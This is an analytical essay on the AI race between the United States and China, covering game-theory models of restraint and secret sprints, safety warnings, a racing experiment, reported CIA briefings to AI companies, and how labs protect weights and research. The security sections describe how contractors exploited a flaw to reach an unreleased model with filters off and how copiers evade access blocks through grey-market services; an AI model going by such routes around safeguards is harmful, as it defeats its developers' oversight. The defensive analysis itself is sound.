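By September 2026 Amodei was calling for companies to "pace the frontier", which means slowing development so that safety research can catch up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms would do so without a government forcing them. Each firm can choose any speed from 0 to 1 and change it at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g below 1. A hazard appears only when the best AI model goes beyond what safety research can handle.

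If the hazard is low, both firms race. If it is high, holding back to speed g is an equilibrium and racing at all times is not. In between, the firms may race or hold back, depending on how long a new model stays inside the company before the rival can observe it.

Suppose a firm breaks the agreement and develops at full speed for a hidden period L, while its rival still moves at a fraction g of that speed. When the rival finds out and starts racing, the cheat has a lead of L × (1 − g). Both now move at full speed, so the rival cannot close the gap, and the cheat earns higher profits until a disaster happens. If g is one half, a six-month hidden sprint produces a lasting lead of three months. A sprint as long as Anthropic's six weeks of internal use of Mythos Preview would give a three-week lead.

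The longest lag at which both firms can still hold back depends heavily on the hazard. In the table, a firm's own progress at full speed adds 50 per cent a year to its profit, its rival's progress at full speed takes away 25 per cent, future profits lose 30 per cent of their value a year, and g is one half. The hazard is constant once the best model goes beyond what safety research can handle. The values are invented, and all are continuous rates.

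| Yearly hazard while racing | Longest lag that still allows restraint |
|---|---|
| Below 12.5% | None |
| 13% | 3 months |
| 15% | 14 months |
| 20% | 4.5 years |
| 25% or more | Any |

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, track and publish their internal progress. Good intelligence on a rival's unreleased models could have the same effect. An intelligence service that discovered a hidden sprint after one month instead of six would cut the resulting lead by five-sixths. But a source the rival does not suspect would reveal cheating without deterring it.

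Faster detection always helps restraint in this model because neither firm doubts that the other would hold back given good reason. Each firm's temptation is to build a lead in secret. In *Racing to Ruin*, where faster detection does not always help, the temptation is to keep going until the rival has shown that it would hold back.

### Warnings that also reveal progress

Rivals learn much about each other from what they choose to announce, but silence can be hard to interpret. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) models two firms that do not know whether the first stage of a project is possible. A firm that solves it early announces the solution and collects the reward. A firm that solves it late keeps quiet, hoping that its competitor will soon give up. A firm that has heard nothing for a long time therefore cannot tell whether its competitor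 has failed or is hiding a success.

Safety warnings create the opposite problem, because they may reveal more than a company wants to. When Anthropic announced what Mythos Preview could do to software, it also told competitors that such a model was possible. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Haotian Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has found verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. Publishing a warning lets defenders protect themselves. The warning gives no direct information about the laboratory's research, but advanced laboratories make such findings more often, so a rival may infer that it is falling behind and speed up.

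Let q be the share of laboratories with such evidence that are advanced, and u the rival's belief at which speeding up becomes worthwhile. A rival that speeds up costs an advanced laboratory K_H and a less advanced one K_L. Reporting brings a reward b, which includes the laboratory's benefit from better defences and any subsidy. It also has a cost that varies randomly between 0 and C. If q is greater than u, a warning sets off pursuit with probability b / b†, up to a maximum of 1, where:

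b† = K_H + (1 − q) × u × (K_H − K_L) / (q − u)

With K_H = 4, K_L = 2, q = 0.6, u = 0.4 and C = 10, the threshold b† is 4 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 2 / 0.2, or 5.6. The table compares two rewards, and its last column adds a confidential channel to defenders that the rival cannot see, with a reward of 2.4.

| | b = 2.8 | b = 4.2 | b = 2.8, with confidential channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that report their evidence | 8% | 12% | 24%, about half of them publicly |
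| Other laboratories that report their evidence | 18% | 27% | 26% |
| Rival's belief that a public warning comes from an advanced laboratory | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chance that a public warning sets off pursuit | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.1 |

The rival's belief stays at 0.4 because laboratories adjust to its behaviour. A higher reward leads more advanced laboratories to report. If the rival still sped up only half the time, the average warning would come from a more advanced sender, and the rival would want to speed up every time. But if it did, so many advanced laboratories would stay silent that speeding up would no longer be worthwhile. The outcome is stable only when the rival is indifferent between speeding up and not, which happens at a belief of exactly 0.4. An official who checked whether warnings were accurate and came from the same mix of laboratories would see no change, even though each warning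 was now more likely to speed up the race.

Whether the warnings make the world safer depends on how effective the defences are. In Ding's numerical example, a warning lowers the risk of an accident by 3 percentage points and pursuit raises it by 4. At a reward of 2.8, each public warning would then lower the risk by one point on balance. At 4.2 the two effects would cancel, and any higher reward would make warnings harmful. Without outside rewards, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk in this model, because a laboratory that faces the same accident as everyone else would not accept the burden of issuing a warning that made the accident more likely.

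The confidential channel works well because advanced laboratories have the most to lose when rivals pursue them, and many of them switch to it. To be useful, it must reach nearly as many defenders as a public warning would, and it must not leak.

Ding gives an example of how quickly a rival can react to news of progress. OpenAI reported that it started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. The model assumes that the rival can still catch up. If a lead were too large to challenge, news of it would discourage the rival from investing, as it does in other models when rivals are far apart.

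### An experiment on falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave when they can see a competitor's exact position. They recruited participants online and paired them to play rival companies. In each round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more right away. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

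The player in front at the end won 100 points, and players who tied shared them. Anyone who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

These rules gave players good reason to watch each other. With a maximum risk of 60 per cent, a player whose rival always chose Unsafe could expect about 27 points from always choosing Unsafe and only 5 from always choosing Safe. If the rival always chose Safe, the player could expect 59 points from always choosing Safe and only 49 from always choosing Unsafe.

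The researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60 per cent, and a separate test of their attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The most reliable pattern was that people followed their opponents. Among players who were level with their opponent and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

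The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first choices (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates point slightly the other way, and those who were ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again.

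All the players had full information, so the experiment cannot show whether hiding the opponent's position would have made them more careful. A setback also hurt only the player who suffered it. The results do support the idea that visible risk-taking spreads between competitors, and suggest that seeing a rival play safe can be calming.

### How well the models fit the United States and China

Roussel and colleagues justify assuming two players by pointing to how concentrated computing power and talent are. Governments could probably negotiate as two players, but several companies in each country also race one another. With five teams instead of two, enmity of 1 and µ = 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of 60 per cent when no team knows any team's capability, and 67 per cent when each team knows either only its own capability or everyone's. Seeing one more rival's progress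 hardly matters when so many others are close behind. An American company might also keep racing after good news about China because of what it knows about rivals in San Francisco.

The two countries are also not level, unlike the firms at the start of *Racing to Ruin*. If both had to stop where they are, the follower would stay behind permanently, and if the leader waited for the follower to catch up, it would lose its advantage. Precise information about the gap would make it harder to avoid a disagreement over which to do.

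The models by Fudenberg and Koh also assume that both players know the hazard, but nobody knows it for advanced AI. Roussel and colleagues put the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15 per cent, partly on the basis of surveys of more than 2,700 researchers, in which between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. Small differences in the hazard can determine whether restraint is possible. In the example of hidden progress, restraint is impossible at 12 per cent but can survive a lag of 14 months at 15 per cent. A leader who thought the danger negligible would also behave just like the type that never stops, so Washington and Beijing may each need to learn what the other believes about the risk as much as how good its models are.

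The assumption that a disaster would be shared is reasonable for loss of control over an AI system, which would threaten its developer and everyone else. It is less reasonable for an accident at one company's data centre or a cyberattack on one country, which might leave the rival unharmed or even better off. The danger may also continue after development stops, since existing models remain in use. Fudenberg and Koh show that in that case a firm should compare the gain from further progress with λ′ / (r + λ), where λ is the hazard, λ′ is how fast it is growing and r is the rate at which the firm discounts future profits. If progress adds 20 per cent a year to profits, r is 10 per cent and the hazard is growing by 6 percentage points a year, then at a hazard of 10 per cent the ratio is 30 per cent and the firm stops. At a hazard of 30 per cent the ratio is only 15 per cent, so the firm continues,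 because it can expect less future profit to protect.

The least realistic assumption may be that news about the rival is always correct, even if it is sometimes late. Two respected indexes differed by about three and a half months on how far Kimi K3 trailed the best American models. A hidden sprint that gained three weeks would be too small to detect with measures that disagree this much, and a country that promised to resume racing at the first sign of cheating might do so because of a measurement error. Satellite photographs would not resolve the uncertainty, because they cannot show whether a data center is training models or serving customers.

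## Whether governments should pass secret intelligence to AI companies

On 8 December 2026, The Washington Post reported that the CIA was giving leading American AI companies secret intelligence about China's AI work. American governments had long said that they did not spy to help their own companies compete. Whether the briefings break that rule depends on what the CIA tells the companies, and little about that is public.

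### The CIA briefings and China's reply

One current and two former officials confirmed the programme to the Post, according to TechSpot's *The CIA is now briefing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026). A new CIA unit runs it. The briefings cover where Chinese developers are making progress, where they are stuck, and which American technologies Chinese intelligence services are trying to obtain. Some of the material is top secret. The current official said Congress knew about the programme.

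Two of the officials named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI as recipients, but the Post could not confirm which companies take part or how detailed the material is. The companies declined to comment or did not respond. The CIA would not explain how the programme fits with the ban on commercial spying.

The most important unknown is how detailed the intelligence would be. A briefing that Chinese laboratories are short of chips would add little to what the companies can read in a newspaper, but a description of how one of those laboratories trained an unreleased model would give them a foreign company's trade secret.

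China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, replied the next day that China was "gravely concerned" and that American agencies had "mischaracterized competition as a security issue", as Stan (2026) reports in *China ‘gravely concerned’ by report of CIA intelligence for US AI labs*. Mao also accused the agencies of stealing other countries' trade secrets. She urged countries to keep AI development open instead of seeking a technological monopoly, according to Xinhua's *Relevant parties should join hands to ensure AI development* (2026). In the reported remarks, she did not mention China's own spying.

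Beijing had already protested in September, when the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said publicly that the United States was spying on China more broadly than before. According to Global Times' *CIA seeks to use all aspects of spying against China* (2026), Ellis reasoned that because the competition is economic, information held by Chinese companies in AI, semiconductors and biotechnology also counts as intelligence. Ellis was talking about what the CIA collects, not who receives it, which was the subject of the Post's report. An agency can study Chinese companies for the President without telling OpenAI anything.

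### What the American rule forbids

President Barack Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 28, issued in 2014, barred American agencies from spying to give "a competitive advantage to U.S. companies and U.S. business sectors commercially". President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14086, issued in 2022, ruled out collecting "foreign private commercial information or trade secrets" for the same purpose. Baker (2025), a former chief lawyer of the National Security Agency, quotes both passages in *Should American Spies Steal Commercial Secrets?* and notes that agencies may still steal a foreign company's secrets for government officials and share intelligence with companies for any purpose except commercial advantage.

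| Activity | Who receives the intelligence | Position under American policy |
|---|---|---|
| Studying foreign technology or sanctions evasion | Government officials | Permitted |
| Catching foreign companies that win contracts with bribes | Government officials | Permitted |
| Spying on the other side in trade talks | American negotiators | Permitted |
| Warning a company that spies or hackers are targeting it | The company | Permitted |
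| Stealing a foreign military's weapons plans | Defence contractors | Permitted |
| Stealing trade secrets to help American companies compete | American companies | Forbidden |
| Telling AI companies about Chinese progress so that they keep their lead | AI companies | Unclear |

Some permitted activities help American companies a great deal. During trade talks with Japan in the 1990s, the Clinton administration bugged the Japanese negotiator's limousine, according to a press report reproduced in Angry Arab's *US and economic espionage* (2014). A good agreement would have mainly benefited the three big American carmakers. During the Cold War, the CIA gave stolen Soviet weapons plans to defence contractors, who used them to design better aircraft and missiles. The contractors profited, but their customer was the American government, and the purpose was to defeat Soviet weapons. An AI company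 that learned a Chinese rival's methods could use them in products it sells to everyone.

The CIA could defend the briefings in several ways. The order restricts the purpose of collection, so an agency that obtained a report to inform the President might be free to share it later. The order governs signals intelligence (intercepted communications and similar material) and may not cover what a recruited employee says. The government could also argue that keeping ahead in AI is a matter of national security, even if the companies also profit.

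These defences are less convincing given what American officials used to say. Goldsmith (2014) notes in *The U.S. Corporate Theft Principle* that James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, described the policy in 2014 as ruling out both theft on behalf of American companies and giving them intelligence that agencies had collected. The officials who spoke to the Post said the briefings were meant to help American companies keep their lead over China, which is hard to distinguish from giving them a competitive advantage.

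### Fifty years of argument

David Cohen, deputy director of the CIA under Obama and Biden, recounts much of the history in *The Case for Economic Espionage* (Foreign Affairs, 2026). The young United States paid bounties for stolen British technology, with the support of Alexander Hamilton, its first treasury secretary. In the early 1970s the Nixon administration considered giving intelligence to American carmakers that were losing ground to Japanese ones, but the President's intelligence advisers called this "inappropriate". Stansfield Turner, President Carter's CIA director, raised the idea again inside the agency and met strong resistance.

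The end of the Cold War revived the idea, because the agencies needed a role and Japan looked like a serious economic threat. Turner argued in 1991 that if economic strength mattered as much as military strength, the country should be willing to steal economic secrets. Robert Gates, who led the CIA in the early 1990s, reported one officer's reply: "prepared to give my life for my country, but not for a company". James Woolsey, CIA director from 1993 to 1995, later wrote in the Wall Street Journal to defend spying on European companies, but his reason was that they used bribes to win contracts. In 1996 an official commission "strongly" endorsed the ban and wrote that intelligence agencies existed to support the government, not the private sector.

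Other governments did not accept that American spying was this restrained. In February 1995 France accused five Americans of political and economic espionage for the CIA and asked them to leave. They had reportedly sought information on French positions in trade and telecommunications talks, which American policy treated as a legitimate target. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency, leaked documents suggesting that the agency had collected communications from foreign businesses. Neither episode proves that Washington passed secrets to American companies, but both show that the American distinction between spying for the government and spying for companies means little to a country whose negotiators or businesses have been spied on.

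France was doing much the same or worse. Pierre Marion, who ran French intelligence in the early 1980s, acknowledged that President François Mitterrand had ordered the theft of American technology companies' secrets. News reports described microphones in the first-class seats of Air France jets. *The Market for Spies*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how the FBI and CIA worked together to find French moles at IBM's headquarters. In 1996 the CIA told the Senate that Israel, China, Russia, Cuba and Iran also spied on American companies. British law expressly lets intelligence agencies serve the country's economic well-being, though that wording does not require them to pass secrets to British companies.

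Obama tried to turn the American rule into an international one. In 2015 China, and then the G20 group of large economies, condemned hacking for commercial advantage. Neither has renewed the pledge, and Baker finds no evidence that Chinese economic espionage has receded. *Offensive Economic Espionage?*, a 2013 article, had proposed letting victims retaliate with their own economic espionage if they could establish which state had attacked them.

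In 2026 the argument moved towards lifting the ban. In March, *Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War, Part 2* (Atkinson, Balbontin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, made more than 100 recommendations for slowing China's progress in advanced industries. It argues that strengthening American industry will not be enough on its own. Slowing China's progress does not necessarily require giving companies secrets, though. Export control officials can use intelligence about a Chinese chip shortage to prolong it, which an AI company mostly cannot do.

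In October, Cohen went further and called on Washington to lift the ban formally. Under his proposal, American agencies would collect commercial secrets and give them to companies working on frontier technologies. The agencies would target only adversaries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and share the results only for technologies the government had designated, according to Guancha's *CIA前高官直说了：咱们要明着偷中国技术* (2026), a Chinese report based on a South China Morning Post article. The Trump administration had not revoked the ban at that point. If the Post's report is right, the CIA had set up at least part of such a system by December without changing the written rule.

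### Why companies might need the intelligence

Cohen's main argument is that the source of important technology has changed. For much of the Cold War, the innovations that mattered most to national security came from government programmes, so an agency that stole a foreign secret could give it to people already working for the state. In AI, most technical intelligence is useful only to people who work for private companies. A President who learns that a Chinese laboratory has found a better training method cannot order the Pentagon to build a comparable model by itself.

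The old rule was also based on the assumption that commercial and military secrets were separate. David Shedd, a former acting head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, alleged in June 2026 that the Chinese military has the first right to use stolen commercial information, according to Domino Theory. If so, a secret that an American company loses to a Chinese competitor may also reach the Chinese military. A former CIA officer quoted by Fox News described the contest as one between a U.S. startup and the resources of China's military.

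Cohen cites 224 known cases of Chinese-sponsored espionage against the United States between 2000 and 2023, more than half of them aimed at commercial technology. Baker describes an elaborate system in which about two dozen Chinese universities receive stolen technology and obtain patents that are then available to Chinese companies. This makes it hard to argue that American restraint has persuaded China to show restraint too.

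Glitz and Meyersson found that industrial espionage raised productivity in East Germany, which had few legal ways to catch up. This does not show that the United States would gain as much by copying the practice. Baker cites Bloomberg's judgement that China leads the world in five industries, including drones, solar panels and high-speed rail. American companies in those industries have much to learn from Chinese ones. In AI the United States is ahead, and American engineers can study many Chinese models and methods for free. Cohen's argument for theft is therefore weaker for AI than for drones, even though the CIA has reportedly begun with AI.

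One argument for sharing is that it would help companies defend themselves against spying. Intelligence agencies already hold information about Chinese spying that companies cannot collect, and a company cannot protect a secret properly if nobody tells it that someone is after it. Former officials asked the House Intelligence Committee for more of this help in July, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026).

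### What could go wrong

A government that briefs AI companies has to choose which ones. Peter Chase, a former American diplomat, told the South China Morning Post that the choice could become a mess and that corruption was the most obvious danger once a government had something valuable to give away. The five companies named to the Post are already among the richest in the field. Briefings useful enough to justify the risk of corruption would put smaller American developers at a further disadvantage.

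An administration could also use access to intelligence as a reward. Officials named Anthropic as a recipient even though it has quarrelled with the Pentagon over limits on military use of Claude, so there is no sign yet that the CIA has excluded a company for political reasons. But a company that hopes to keep receiving secrets may hesitate to criticise the government. Because the briefings are secret, a company left out may never know that it has grounds to complain.

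Baker takes favouritism seriously but thinks rules could limit it. The government could begin with industries it already subsidises against Chinese competition, or with those China has targeted. Companies would need security clearances, audited defences against hackers and limits on foreign investors. These conditions are reasonable and would make the choice of companies less arbitrary, but they favour large companies with lawyers and security departments, so the benefits would be no more evenly spread.

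Intelligence officers might be corrupted too. Baker suspects that Chinese generals sold stolen secrets to the highest bidder, and that this is why President Xi Jinping moved much of the spying from the army to the Ministry of State Security. Baker admits this account may be wrong. Officers in any service would face the same temptation if they learned what each secret was worth to a company valued at hundreds of billions of dollars.

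Each briefing also puts the source at risk. Suppose that each employee who attends has a 1 per cent chance a year of revealing something that exposes it, carelessly or deliberately. The chance of at least one such leak in a year is then 39 per cent if five companies send ten people each, and a little under 10 per cent if they send two each. The 1 per cent figure is invented, but secrets are hard to keep at AI companies because staff often move between rivals and Chinese intelligence services are trying to recruit or hack them. A company can also expose a source through its actions, for example by dropping a line of research the week after a Chinese laboratory has quietly done so.

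China has threatened to retaliate. Its Ministry of Commerce responded to Ellis's remarks in *商务部新闻发言人就美国中情局高官公开表示对中国开展间谍活动答记者问* (2026), which promised "necessary measures" under the Counter-Espionage Law. In October the ministry published draft rules to protect trade secrets from foreigners, and the science ministry proposed limits on exports of 14 technologies, including some in AI. China might have taken both steps anyway. If it did retaliate, it would mainly hurt American companies with staff and factories in China, which are often not the companies that would gain from the policy. Anthropic, for example, does not sell Claude there.

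The same statement shows how the briefings hurt American diplomacy. It accused Washington of double standards, quoting its own 2014 directive and 2022 order. When American officials accuse Chinese companies of distilling American models, they rely on a distinction between spying for security and stealing for profit, and the briefings blur that distinction. Cohen could answer that complaints have not stopped Chinese theft, and what happened to the 2015 pledge supports that.

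Complaints seem to have worked better with allies. According to the Atlantic Council's *Is China's economic espionage the 'most aggressive' in the world?*, American officials warned one close ally in 1992 and a European ally in the mid-1990s to spy less on American companies or face reprisals, and both times the spying declined. The threat of reprisals probably did more than the moral argument, but it would have been awkward to make if the CIA had been supplying American companies with European secrets. Cohen's list of targets would preserve some of this influence if allies believed that they were not on it.

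Chase also worries about harm to the intellectual property system, and asks who would apply for patents in a country known for stealing technology. Patents are a weak example because patent offices publish them. The worry is more convincing for information that companies give regulators in confidence. A foreign AI developer might refuse to let an American agency test an unreleased model if it thought the results would reach OpenAI.

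*The Ethics of Economic Espionage* objects that spying for one country's companies harms foreign competitors that may have done nothing to deserve it. This objection would hold even if the policy worked perfectly. American officials might reply that several Chinese developers copied American models, but that would hardly justify spying on a Chinese start-up that had copied nobody. Cohen's limit by country would not protect such a start-up.

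Finally, the briefings could speed up the AI race. In formal models, developers tend to take more risks when they learn that a rival is close, while learning that a rival has stalled can make them more cautious. The CIA reportedly passes on both kinds of news. Wrong reports would increase the danger, because the main American laboratories would all receive the same mistake at once and nobody outside the government could correct it. A government that wanted its companies to hurry would also be tempted to stress the alarming reports, and executives could not check what it had left out.

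### Which briefings would change a laboratory's decisions

The table lists the laboratory decisions each briefing might change and how many people would need to know. The last column is a judgement about the written rule and how officials have explained it.

| Subject of the briefing | Decision it could change | Who would need to know | Conflict with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese services are targeting a particular team or system | What to protect and whom to warn | Security staff, those targeted | None |
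| An unreleased Chinese model is very good at hacking | When to start repairing software | A few executives, security staff | Little |
| China's overall progress and plans | Release dates and investment | A few executives | Possible |
| A method that failed in a Chinese laboratory | Which experiments to run | Some researchers | Strong |
| A method that worked in a Chinese laboratory | How to train the next model | Many engineers | Strong |

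Warnings about spying are the easiest intelligence to act on. A company that learns which of its projects a foreign service wants can restrict access to them within days. Some companies may badly need these warnings. In *Ramping Up Corporate Counterintelligence*, Eichensehr (2026) urges Congress to find out whether other companies are, like the chipmaker Nvidia, at risk of espionage and unaware of it. Such warnings raise few of the objections above, because they help a company protect what it has without taking anything from others.

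News of China's overall progress may affect a company's decisions less, even though it sounds more important. In the earlier example of a company choosing whether to rush a release, perfect information about its Chinese rival was worth 16 units. Suppose the company also has an American competitor and should rush if either of them is close. If the American competitor has a 50% chance of being close, regardless of how close the Chinese rival is, perfect information about the Chinese rival is worth only 3 units. If that chance is above 5/9, the information is worth nothing, because the company would rush even after learning that the Chinese rival was far behind. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are in roughly this position, since each has strong American competitors.

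Secret intelligence would change an American AI company's plans only if it revealed something surprising enough to outweigh domestic competition. A reliable report that a Chinese laboratory had an unreleased model far ahead of anything on sale might lead a company to move its best staff or give defenders early access to its own models. Companies might also be more willing to slow down if they learned that Chinese developers had done so, although each would still have to worry about the others. Either report would probably have to come from secret sources.

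Knowing where Chinese developers are stuck could save a laboratory money, if the briefing explains why they are stuck. Suppose a laboratory is about to spend $40 million on experiments that have a 30 per cent chance of producing a method worth $200 million. It should go ahead, because the expected gain is $20 million. It then learns that a capable Chinese team tried the same method and failed. If such a team would fail with a sound method only a quarter of the time, the chance that the method works drops to about 10 per cent, and the laboratory should cancel to avoid an expected loss of about $21 million. But if the Chinese team had so few chips that it would have failed 80 per cent of the time even with a sound method, the chance is still about 26 per cent, and the laboratory should carry on. A briefing that reported the failure without mentioning the shortage of chips could lead the laboratory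 to cancel experiments worth running.

A working method could be very valuable to an American company with plenty of compute, but only if it arrives in time. If the Chinese developer will publish the method in three months, and the agencies need two months to collect it and one to disguise the source and clear the report for release, the company would gain no lead. Moonshot AI publishes its weights so soon after launch that the agencies would have to obtain its methods well before then. Methods that Chinese companies never publish would stay useful for longer.

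Briefings that describe a training method are also harder to keep secret. An executive can change a release date without explaining why, but engineers have to be told about a new training method before they can use it. The CIA would have to give dozens of them security clearances or let the company present the method as its own idea. Briefings on methods, which are the most likely to qualify as trade secrets, are therefore also the most likely to expose a source.

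Intelligence officers may not know which of these details matter. Baker recalls hearing of a general who, after excellent briefings before the first invasion of Iraq, asked how deep the sand was because his tanks had to cross it, and nobody could tell him. Baker concludes that good commercial intelligence requires officers who spend time in the laboratory and customers who tell them when a report is useless. An AI researcher might likewise care less about China's national strategy than about how many of a rival's training runs had crashed, and why. But a researcher who tells the CIA which Chinese details would be most useful is helping the agency choose what to steal. The more closely the agency follows that advice, the harder it is to claim that it collected the secrets for the government and only happened to share them.

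## How companies and states protect what they know

AI companies can make their secrets harder to steal, but most protective measures also slow their own work or make their products less useful. Each measure guards only some types of information. For example, a limit on outgoing data can stop a thief from copying a model's weights, but not an engineer from describing a training method in conversation.

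### Securing the weights

In May 2025 Anthropic said its main protections for model weights included limiting how much data could leave its systems, controlling which software could run on employees' computers, and requiring two people to authorise sensitive actions. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* explains that under the two-person rule, nobody has permanent access to the most important systems. An employee who needs access must give a coworker a reason and receives it for a limited time, so a thief inside the company would need an accomplice or a careless colleague.

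Limits on outgoing data protect model weights because the files are so large. Suppose a model's weights fill two terabytes and the company caps outgoing traffic at 10 megabits a second. Copying the weights out would take nearly 19 days even if the thief used the whole allowance, which gives security staff time to notice. The same cap does little to protect research documents, since a thief could copy a 100-megabyte folder in 80 seconds.

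RAND's 2024 report on securing AI model weights defined five security levels. Level 3 can probably stop criminal groups and dishonest employees. Level 4 can probably stop most standard operations by the most capable states, and level 5 can probably stop most of their top-priority operations. A 2026 essay, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, places the leading companies at about level 3, which is too low to keep out a determined state. The essay does not describe an inspection of any company's systems, so the rating is an informed judgement. It is consistent with Anthropic's policy, quoted in *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, under which the standard the company was applying did not cover the threat from employees working for a foreign state.

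Some companies have begun to go further. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 described a level 4 measure that lets computers run only approved software. The company's limits on outgoing data still fell short of level 4 because it enforced them in the network rather than in hardware. OpenAI promises extra protection during development for any model that reaches its "Critical" level of capability, even if it never releases the model. *Closing the AI Security Gap* finds the details of that promise vague or missing, and notes that a company may never test some internal models thoroughly enough to know whether they have reached such a level.

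The essay recommends stricter security for any internal model that is riskier than the company's best public one. Such a model might be more capable, or might be a version without safeguards that researchers use for testing. This approach is sensible because guarding a few models closely disrupts a company less than applying maximum security everywhere.

Anthropic had several lapses in the spring of 2026. In March a misconfigured website system revealed Mythos Preview before its planned announcement, and Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool Claude Code. In April unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* relays Anthropic's account of what was apparently the same incident. A few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to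 get a key to models outside their assigned work, and they could use Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic closed the gap within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip. Nobody took any weights, though the contractors could have collected the model's answers.

### Protecting what employees know

Algorithmic insights are harder to guard than model weights because they exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways these insights can leak. The experts they consulted thought that recruiting insiders and exploiting careless staff were highly feasible even for unsophisticated attackers.

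Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, where employees know only what their own work requires. They define five levels of protection for insights, separate from the levels for weights. The first two are ordinary good practice and cost little. Level 3 adds formal rules for classifying documents, separate networks and a programme for detecting disloyal insiders, all of which an AI company could probably start now. Levels 4 and 5 would change how researchers live and work, with isolated rooms shielded against electronic eavesdropping, government-style background checks, and limits on travel and communication. Companies might need government help to reach these levels.

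Restricting information to separate teams slows research because good ideas often come from combining several teams' results. A team may also repeat an experiment that has already failed for another team. A company can reduce these problems by restricting only the details of its newest methods and sharing them with all its researchers after a few months. It can also protect weights more strictly than insights if it thinks attackers mainly want the weights. Protecting insights more strictly than weights would make little sense, since a thief can work out some of a model's techniques from its weights.

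Background checks before hiring can exclude people with hidden ties to a foreign state, but those ties are hard to find. Tom Lyons, a former CIA officer who now helps companies resist economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that no American law requires new employees to disclose that they also draw a salary from a foreign talent programme (Lyons (2026), in *Stealth Stealing*). Background checks also cannot predict what an employee will do later. The former Google engineer Linwei Ding joined the company in 2019 and began copying its secrets three years later, while a Chinese start-up was trying to recruit him. Monitoring for unusual copying and undisclosed outside jobs would have been more useful in his case than stricter screening before he was hired.

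### Limiting what customers can learn

A company that sells access to a model cannot hide the model's answers, but it can hide the reasoning behind them. OpenAI has done this since o1, its first reasoning model, and gives users a summary instead. Hiding the reasoning denies copiers worked examples of how the model solves problems, but it also denies honest customers and outside researchers a way to check how the model reached an answer.

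Companies also choose their customers. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and OpenAI gives only defenders it has vetted the versions of its models with the fewest restrictions on hacking. Such limits work better for a model with a few dozen approved users than for one on general sale. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe how Chinese companies reached American models through "transfer stations", grey-market services that forward requests and hide their origin. When an American company blocked one route, automatic systems switched to another. The agencies advise companies to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and subscriptions used far more than one customer would normally need.

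The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected copiers. A copier may waste weeks training a model on slightly worse answers, whereas one whose account is closed can open another. But false alarms could harm many honest customers. Suppose a company has 100,000 accounts, 100 of which belong to copiers, and its detection system catches 90 per cent of copiers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other customers. It will flag 90 copiers and 999 other customers, so about eleven in every twelve accounts that receive altered answers will belong to honest customers. Those customers are worse off than if the company had banned them, because they do not know that the answers have become less reliable.

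The company could reduce false alarms by checking only its heaviest users, since copiers need many answers. It could also alter answers only when several types of evidence suggest copying. The copiers might still notice, since Chinese companies, according to the agencies, run sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures. A copier can discard a program that fails to run, but it would have more trouble recognising a correct explanation that was less instructive than usual.

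### Holding back papers and models

Leading American companies publish little about their newest methods, but secrecy protects a method for only a limited time. In the earlier example, a rival would take nine months to get a technique working on its own, or three months with a published version. If the owner publishes after six months, the rival has the technique working in month nine either way. Publication would save the rival some research costs but no time, so keeping the technique secret beyond six months adds little to the owner's lead.

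Delaying a model's release also protects its outputs, because rivals cannot test or distil a model they cannot use. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed in a report on its models' risks that it had an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). A company that delays a release gives up revenue and customer feedback, and the unreleased weights become a more attractive target the longer they stay ahead of every model on sale.

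### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Ding took knowledge of how to build an AI supercomputer, not a model. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the more than 2,000 pages he took described Google's own AI chips, its systems built from graphics processors, a network card that moves data quickly between machines, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. Ding uploaded them to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. By early 2023 he was setting up his own company in China, and he told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

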